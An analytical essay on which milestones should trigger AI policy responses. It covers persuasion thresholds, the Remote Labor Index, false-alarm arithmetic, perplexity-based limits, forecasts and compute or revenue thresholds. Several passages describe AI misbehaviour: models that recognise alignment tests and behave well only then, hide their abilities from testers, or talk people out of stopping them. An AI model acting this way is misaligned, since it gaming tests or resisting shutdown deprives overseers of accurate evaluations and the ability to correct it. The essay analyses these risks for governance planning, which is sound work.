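- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- impossible with the tools available before frontier AI;
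- immediate, or impossible to put right once it has happened.

OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. The most likely are severity and measurability, since an increase in tribalism has no death toll and no agreed test. It is less clear whether persuasion fails the last criterion, that the harm be immediate or impossible to put right. Harm from persuasion is rarely immediate, but if it went as far as Kokotajlo imagines, it might be impossible to put right because people might lose the ability to organise a remedy. OpenAI's criteria therefore suit dangers that look like an attack or an accident, but they exclude persuasion, which might weaken the response to all the other dangers.

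Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people. It called the level exploratory and said the threat moves slowly enough for society's existing defences to have time to work.

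The two companies therefore disagree less than their lists suggest. Both think persuasion works slowly and rely heavily on society to resist it. Google DeepMind considers the evidence good enough to keep testing, while OpenAI prefers to ban political manipulation in its rules and investigate people who break them. OpenAI was still using its 2025 categories when it rated Astra in September 2026. The revision it announced that August covered monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention bringing persuasion back.

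The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI narrows the difference further. Both companies signed it in 2025, and it lists harmful manipulation as one of four serious risks that developers have to assess. OpenAI therefore still has to consider manipulation in Europe, even though its own framework leaves it out.

Google DeepMind has the better case for continuing to test, because a company that stops measuring will not notice if models become much more persuasive. OpenAI's argument that the solutions lie largely outside AI companies is also sound, and it implies that governments and schools should start on those solutions now, since they will get no signal to start from any company's threshold.

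### Choosing a trigger for each danger

A government could adopt a trigger for cyber offence today. It might require stronger safeguards once any model completes a hardened range in half its attempts, and milder ones once a model completes half the steps. AISI would have to keep building harder ranges, more often than one every five months. The rule should also count the developer's preliminary findings, as OpenAI's framework does, because OpenAI knew about Astra long before AISI published.

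A single persuasion score would be a poor trigger for action. If a government required action only when a chatbot could move opinions by 20 points, a campaign could still do serious harm by using a ten-point chatbot on a large audience. Monitoring how people use the technology would make more sense, as Painter suggested for abilities that are hard to test. The government could require parties to report how many voters their chatbots talk to, and to give outside researchers access to the conversations once that number passes a set limit. This would detect a campaign only after it had begun, so the researchers would need to be ready before the election was called.

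## The drop-in remote worker as a milestone

Holding down an office job takes a wider set of skills than breaking into a network, but not as wide a set as most definitions of AGI require. Some people who follow AI therefore watch for an agent that an employer could take on like a new employee. Millions of employers and workers would notice it, so it could make a good trigger if it came early enough.

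### One phrase, three milestones

The idea of the drop-in remote worker comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes ago and had not yet read any company documents. He thought that to become a colleague, AI needed to absorb an employer's background knowledge, work on one project for weeks and use a computer as a person does. An employer could then add the agent to its messaging channels, train it like any new employee and leave it to finish a large project. He expected this by 2027.

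People now use the phrase "drop-in remote worker" for at least three milestones:

- **A capable agent** can do a remote job as well as an ordinary employee, even if engineers have to spend months setting it up.
- **An easy-to-install agent** can do the job without the employer having to redesign the work around it.
- **Widespread use** means that agents actually do a large share of remote work, such as half.

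A capable agent might be useless to a firm whose records are scattered across old software and its employees' memories. Even if an agent is easy to install, a regulator might forbid its use or customers might insist on a person.

Aschenbrenner thought that the economic effect of drop-in workers could be sudden because they would be easy to install. Firms have to do a lot of tedious work to get value from a half-capable AI, and many would still be doing that work when a drop-in worker arrived that needed hardly any of it. He called the resulting jump in value a "sonic boom". If he was right, firms would widely use drop-in workers soon after AI became capable enough, but there would be little gradual build-up to warn anyone.

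### Earlier than AGI, or AGI under another name

A drop-in remote worker does its job on a computer, so AI could reach this milestone without waiting for the robotics that several definitions of AGI require. It wouldn't need rare expertise either, because employers mostly hire people without it. An AI could answer customers' emails or keep a small firm's accounts well enough to be worth employing, yet still fall short of the 90th-percentile professional in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

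However, much of an employee's value lies in the abilities that have been hardest to build into AI. A good bookkeeper learns which supplier sends invoices late, remembers this next month, and knows when a discrepancy is worth raising with the boss. Learning on the job, managing long projects and using judgement are close to the weaknesses Cotra identified in AI agents. If an AI with today's knowledge gained all three, few mental skills would still separate it from AGI. Aschenbrenner himself treated the drop-in remote worker and AGI as the same thing, describing AGI as AI that could automate basically every job people can do remotely.

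The disagreement is partly about how many jobs the agent must be able to do. AI research is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do AI research. An AI that can do only bookkeeping might arrive years earlier.

| Milestone | Timing relative to automated AI research | Timing relative to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of one ordinary remote job | Could come well before | Before most definitions |
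| Capable of every remote job | At the same time or later | Close to definitions that cover all desk work, but before those that need robots |
| Easy for most firms to install | Probably later, because AI companies can adapt their own work to an awkward agent | Depends on how many jobs it must do |
| Doing half of all remote work | Probably years later | Could come after AGI |

Forecasts vary as widely as the definitions. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. AI could meet this definition and still be unable to do AI research, which might be among the other 10% of jobs. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

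### What tests of real work have found

The best-known test of the idea is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and a typical project cost $200.

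An agent receives the same brief and files as a human professional. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the most common faults were amateurish quality and unfinished work, such as videos that stopped too early.

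In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had completed about 38 projects. It still struggled with details that a client would notice. When a brief called for a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, Fable 5's design looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

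Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. The testers had raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5, allowed up to 24 hours, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. An employer could do the same, so the new scores are probably a fairer measure of what agents can do.

If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they did between the two dates, the best agent would complete half the projects by about March 2027 and 90% by around the end of that year. Two scores from different set-ups are a poor basis for a forecast, but they do show that the 2.5% was little reason for comfort. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

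The agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Current models could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. This is some evidence against the view that agents fall short of employees because they lack stamina. But the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with a client or waiting to see whether something worked, and these parts of a job most need memory and judgement.

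Other tests give very different impressions of how close the milestone is. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* *Agents' Last Exam*, from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, appeared a few months later.

| Test | Work | Human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours on average | 74% (February 2026) |
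| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours on average | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours on average | 4% (February 2026), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 computer-based tasks from 55 fields | Often days or weeks | 30.6% (July 2026) |

A government that had promised to act once AI could do "half of remote tasks" would have had to act by February 2026 if it measured this with GDPval, but would still have been waiting in July if it used the Remote Labor Index.

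*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed. Software checks the agents' results against the experts' own. The best agent tested, which used GPT-5.5, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The average agent passed under 1% of the hardest. The 30.6% figure comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which listed GPT-5.6 Sol first among 20 entries a month later.

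Even a perfect score on one of these tests would not show that AI could hold a job. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three tests they compared, the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. They would expect an AI that did this reliably to change jobs rather than replace workers, who would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing employment, because it links professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned from earlier ones.

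Testing for a drop-in worker also takes skilled human labour. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match the crude 3D model it was supposed to show. A judge would have to open the model to notice the mismatch. Anyone who tied a law or a contract to the automated score could have acted on a large overestimate.

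### From ability to use

Alexander also estimates how long use will lag behind ability. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will within ten years. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far, and a capable AI could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades, would presumably estimate a longer lag.

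Alexander's median estimate is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive four years after AGI. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has taken over half of office work.

Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and the point of no return is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten, the same odds he gives for the gap between ability and use. If the two gaps were independent, a plan that waited for AI to do half of knowledge work would have roughly an even chance of starting before the point of no return, and a lower chance of finishing. The gaps are probably related, because Alexander thinks AI would most likely need to be in wide use before people lost the ability to stop it. Widespread use would then come first, but perhaps not by much. He also describes an exception in which AI, before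 it has spread very far, becomes persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

In the scenario he considers most likely, AI meets his definition of AGI in 2031 and takes over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around then or in the early 2040s. Suppose AI is doing half the work in 2038 and the point of no return is 2040. A three-year response would finish in 2034, six years before that point, if it started when AI met his definition, but in 2041, a year after it, if it started only when AI was doing half the work.

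Figures from 2026 suggest that trying AI is much more common than handing work over to it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in an August survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, only one in five said that AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. That figure includes people who delegate only an occasional task, so the share of all work that AI does must be much smaller.

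Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 American job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. The count excludes cuts by employers that didn't mention AI, and it may include some that employers blamed on AI because that looked better than admitting to falling sales.

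Freelance work might change first, because a client can replace a freelancer without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting from some kinds of work to others, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this reassuring result, but the result fits Brand and Burnham's expectation that AI will change jobs before it replaces them.

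### The case that ordinary jobs come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will transform ordinary work before it takes over research. The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its authors' views rather than Epoch AI's official position.

They first argue that research and development (R&D) contributes only modestly to economic growth. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth of that growth, to R&D. Around half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so AI companies have far more to gain by automating ordinary jobs than R&D.

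Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six by reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The other eight tasks required laboratory work, specialised equipment or coordination with colleagues. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it could already do most other jobs.

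They therefore expect AI's effects to be "diffuse and salient", meaning spread across the economy and visible to everyone. Several waves of job losses would come before AI caused explosive growth, and public opinion would change profoundly in the meantime. If they are right, a trigger based on use might give years of warning, and politicians could tell that AI had met it without secret company data.

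The example of the medical scientist applies poorly to AI research, however, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Aschenbrenner made this point when he argued that automating AI research alone would be enough to start a feedback loop. Developers' priorities also favour automating AI research first. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 American occupations. It found that the tests concentrated on programming, while most employment and pay were in other fields.

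Daniel Paleka expects this imbalance to grow. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, he predicts a year or two in which AI companies assign their best people to skills that speed up AI research, leaving public models much worse at other jobs than they could be. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists later and more abruptly than researchers. In that case, a trigger based on ordinary jobs would give little warning.

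The events of 2026 so far fit Paleka's order better. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, in a year when AI accounted for very few job losses. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, whose claim is about AI taking over research completely. An October article from Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the economics, it doesn't follow that commercial use is a safe trigger for changing strategy. A company's revenue may come overwhelmingly from customer service and accounting, while the risk comes from a few thousand agents doing research in its own data centre. Those agents may run on a model that no outside employer can buy, and sales and employment figures would not reflect that model until the company released it.

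### Which plans the milestone suits

Labour policy is the most natural use for this milestone, because it deals directly with job loss. Widespread use of AI would still be a late trigger for new laws. If a law takes three years to come into force, and AI takes over half the work three years after it becomes capable of doing so, a government that starts when AI becomes capable will have the law ready just in time, while one that waits for widespread use will leave people without help for the first three years. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that governments should start now, before working out whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. They could reserve the most expensive measures, such as long-term income support, until agents pass tests of whole jobs.

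Public persuasion can more safely wait until drop-in remote workers are in use. People are more likely to listen once they or their neighbours have lost work, and a campaign with its material ready can respond within weeks. The Center for AI Safety has already begun, with an online tool that estimates the wages lost per person from each state's AI-related job cuts and puts the figure on a shareable card. But voters angry about jobs may demand compensation rather than safer AI, so campaigners would still have to explain how job losses are connected to AI safety.

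A safety organisation with money but too few staff could plan to expand its research once agents can do the work unsupervised. It could find out when that happens by testing agents on a few of its own past projects.

The milestone comes too late for measures that must be in place before AI research speeds up, such as protecting model weights, controlling how companies use AI in their own research, and agreeing on ways to verify an international slowdown. A company that had decided to strengthen its security once agents could complete half the projects in the Remote Labor Index would not yet have started, based on the July scores. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold.

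## What narrow milestones miss and how general ones can still help

Anthropic's AI research threshold and OpenAI's cyber threshold both led to action before AI met any demanding definition of AGI. But each covers only the danger it describes. Anyone who replaces one general trigger with several narrow ones has to trust that the list of dangers is complete and that the companies running the tests will report what they find.

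### Dangers outside the list

People can set a milestone for a danger only after someone has imagined it. Forethought's list of challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring ranges from AI takeover to space governance, and it includes unknown unknowns, which no company can write a test for.

Thresholds can also miss a familiar danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the example of a company with poor security. Thieves could steal its research discoveries and use them to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model, so tests of its models would not reveal the danger. No capability test prompted OpenAI's September pause either.

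A company that sets a threshold can usually change it, as OpenAI did when it dropped its threshold for persuasion, a danger with no agreed measure. A company can also train a model to pass a test that would let the company proceed, such as one showing that the model refuses dangerous requests. This training may improve the model's score more than its behaviour.

Tests can overstate what a model can do or miss its bad behaviour. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. A trigger tied to that test could therefore go off too early. In another update, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting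 looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave well only during the test, and a trigger that depends on catching bad behaviour would then never go off.

Narayanan thinks the best target for regulation is closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with no human step. He considers this more important and more tractable than limits on computing power, superintelligence or levels of harm, because it is where people could lose control. However, closed-loop self-improvement is one end of a spectrum of AI involvement in AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Only a company's staff and the evaluators it lets in can see how far along the spectrum its research has moved, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how little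 of that evidence may reach anyone else.

### Five triggers and their mistakes

Suppose a government adopts five narrow triggers for the next three years. A false alarm occurs when a trigger goes off although its danger is not close, and a miss occurs when the danger arrives without setting off the trigger. All the figures are invented. The last column gives the chance of at least one false alarm from each row's trigger and those above it.

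| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI research automation | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Help with biological weapons | 20% | 15% | 39% |
| Escaping human control | 15% | 35% | 48% |
| Mass persuasion | 25% | 50% | 61% |

If none of the dangers is close and the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 39%. The government therefore has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm, although no single trigger has more than a 25% chance of one. If all five dangers arrive, there is also an 80% chance that at least one trigger fails to go off.

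Real errors would probably have common causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mistake that sets off all five triggers, such as test questions leaking into the models' training data, while each trigger's overall chance of a false alarm stays the same. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 41%, but the chance of five false alarms together rises from about one in 9,000 with independent errors to at least 10%. Officials would probably take five simultaneous alarms as overwhelming evidence, even if a single mistake had caused them all. A model that hid its abilities from testers could also make every trigger miss at once.

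Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures of research automation together, because each has different weaknesses. If the government acted only when at least two of its five triggers went off, the chance of acting on false alarms would fall from 61% to 20%, assuming the triggers' errors are independent. But it would also ignore a genuine cyber danger that set off only one trigger.

A false alarm is not always a reason to regret acting. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if

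p × B > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is genuine, B is the damage the response would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the response. Suppose there is a 30% chance that research automation becomes dangerous within the three years. Its trigger then has a 24% chance of going off correctly (0.3 × 0.8) and a 10.5% chance of going off falsely (0.7 × 0.15), so an alarm is genuine about 70% of the time. If the chance of dangerous mass persuasion is only 10%, the persuasion alarm is genuine about 18% of the time.

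If a response would prevent $1 billion of damage in either case, it is worth about $700 million after the research alarm and $180 million after the persuasion alarm. The government should pay for $100 million of extra monitoring after either alarm, but it should order a $500 million shutdown only after the research alarm. This supports attaching cheap, reversible measures to unreliable triggers. However, the calculation leaves out the risk that officials will ignore an alarm after two or three false ones.

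### One milestone for everybody

A general milestone could give governments and the public a single event to plan around. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that for several years most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app. People who expected much more from AI could win support only for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. Few ministers will follow an argument about how much progress research effort yields, but most would understand that AI could now do nearly all office work.

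This works only if everyone uses the words in the same way. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. Official language can make the problem worse. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September the US president ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A law meant to take effect when superintelligence arrives would now be hard to interpret, because officials would already be using the term for ordinary chatbots.

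General milestones can also give some protection against unforeseen dangers, because if a danger depends on broad ability, a general measure may rise before the danger arrives. Such a measure doesn't show which safeguard to build, so it suits preparations that would help in many situations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy of this kind. RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, for instance by developing technology to verify international agreements, training regulators who understand AI and writing "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

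General milestones also suit slow, broad changes. A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages needs to know how much of all work AI can do, which a cyber test barely measures. The same goes for a school system deciding what to teach children who will start work in fifteen years. Neither has to finish adapting before AI research speeds up, although both would benefit from starting early.

### A limit that rises in steps

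On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a general trigger with many steps in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

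This avoids one weakness of AGI as a trigger, because no one has to decide whether AI has reached a single endpoint. Each step can require a little more protection than the last. Companies would also have to show that the safeguards work before going further, whereas a promise to act at AGI lets them build first and respond afterwards.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually appear probabilities of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

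(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so a better model has a lower perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict an enormous body of text, and that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

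Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A government that had tied safeguards to perplexity in 2023 would have seen almost no reason to act while AI agents learned to do hours of skilled work. Pretraining then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the score would have caught up quickly.

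Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model's software divides words into pieces. Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI had used only a small amount of text that its models had not seen in training. Perplexity also compares a model with a body of text, while Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people. Someone would have to decide which score means a model is too much smarter than a person, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

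Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, choose anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far. But if several companies agreed on a numerical limit and an inspector, their agreement would be much easier to enforce than OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a rival. They should probably combine perplexity with tests of finished models, so that they don't miss rapid progress elsewhere when progress in pretraining is slow.

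### Acting before the milestone

The obvious remedy for a late milestone is to act on a forecast of it. A government might promise to begin drafting emergency laws once the median forecast puts AGI no more than three years away. This could work even if the dangers came before AGI, as long as forecasters saw AGI coming early enough.

In the earlier notation, G is the gap between the dangerous abilities and AGI, D is the detection lag, R is the response time and W is the window between the dangerous abilities and the point of no return. If people act K months before AGI, their response is in time if

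G + D + R − K ≤ W

In the earlier invented example, a law that takes three years to finish would be 21 months late if legislators waited for AGI before starting. If they started three years sooner, it would be 15 months early. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers towards overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, so the extra time might also lead to a better law.

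However, K is the head start people actually get, and the rule ensures three years only if the forecast is right. If forecasters expect AGI 18 months later than it comes, K is 18 months and the law is finished three months late. Superforecasters and AI experts have both recently erred in this direction. Even if the median forecast is unbiased, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives sooner.

Forecasts can also change suddenly. A revision as large as the one to the stronger Metaculus question in mid-2026 could use up two-thirds of a three-year head start. The median can also move later after a government has begun to act, leaving ministers to decide whether to continue. Averaging the median over six months would make the rule steadier but slower to respond. Once laws or large sums depend on a forecast, anyone with an interest in the outcome has a reason to try to influence the forecast.

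The wording of the question may matter most of all. Here is how the three-year rule would have worked with forecasts from 2026:

| Forecast | Median date | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Metaculus question, July | September 2027 | Yes, with 14 months to go |
| Stronger Metaculus question, July | November 2030 | No, more than four years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May | 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century | No, more than two decades away |

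Since at least October 2025, the weaker question's median had been no more than three years away. A government that wrote "AGI" into the rule without specifying which question to use could defend either acting at once or waiting until the 2040s.

A lower probability threshold would make the rule more cautious. In July, forecasters gave the stronger question a one-in-four chance of resolving by March 2028, 20 months away. A rule that required action at a 25% chance within three years would already have applied, although the median rule would not. A government could start cheap preparations at 25% and save expensive ones for 50%, which would give it more time to prepare but lead to more false alarms about AGI.

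Forecasts can improve narrow triggers in the same way, and Anthropic's "observes or expects" wording already allows for this. A company's expectation about its own research may be more accurate than a public forecast of AGI because the company has far better data, but it is also much harder for outsiders to check.

### Computing power and revenue

Laws can avoid many arguments about a model's abilities by setting thresholds for training compute or the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same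 two conditions.

Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so the condition can apply before there is a model to run benchmarks on. An auditor can also check accounts and computing records without judging whether a machine is intelligent.

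But neither condition measures danger. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only a twenty-seventh as many in three years, and its developer would no longer be covered. If legislators lowered the limit to keep up, they would also cover more harmless models. The revenue condition spares small firms paperwork, but a laboratory that kept a powerful model to itself and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. The condition also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales surged in January 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

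These faults are tolerable in a trigger for publishing plans and reporting incidents, since a false alarm does a company little harm. They would be much worse in a trigger for halting development.

A more ambitious approach is to regulate how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety, and research that makes AI more capable, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They would also cap the share that goes to capabilities research, and they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Outsiders could see from these disclosures that a company was shifting its chips into capabilities research well before its next model appeared.

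Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait between models to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. A rule that restricts the wrong input can therefore achieve very little. These estimates come from members of one group, the AI Futures Project, and are very uncertain.

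In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a compute cap with a limit on the models that companies may use for research. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the limit on models would have a more lasting effect. The group doesn't want to wait for a capability threshold. Westover compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

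### Matching the trigger to the change

The table compares five kinds of trigger on the features that decide whether a plan can use them.

| Type of trigger | Lead time | Clarity | Who can observe it | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Little or none for dangers that come first | Poor, unless the definition names its tests | The developer first, and others after a release or a ruling | Education, taxation and quick public campaigns |
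| Forecast of AGI | Up to several years, less any error in the forecast | A clear number, but often a disputed question | Anyone, if forecasters publish | Drafting laws, negotiating treaties and training specialists |
| General measure with steps, such as perplexity | Depends on the distance between steps | A clear score with an uncertain link to danger | The developer and its auditors | Extra testing and monitoring before each step |
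| Risk-linked milestone | Months in the cyber and AI research cases of 2026 | Good for cyber offence and poor for persuasion | Usually the developer and chosen evaluators | Safeguards against that particular danger |
| Computing power or revenue | Can start before training, though revenue rules lag | Good | The developer, auditors and sometimes investors | Reporting duties, inspections and caps on research |

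A plan can use several of these triggers in sequence. A company with an 18-month programme to protect model weights might begin design work in response to a forecast, buy the equipment when it commits to a training run above a set size, and restrict staff access when results on a cyber or research test approach the threshold. Starting early risks paying for some unnecessary plans if the forecast is wrong, but it means most of the slow work is already complete if the test is wrong.
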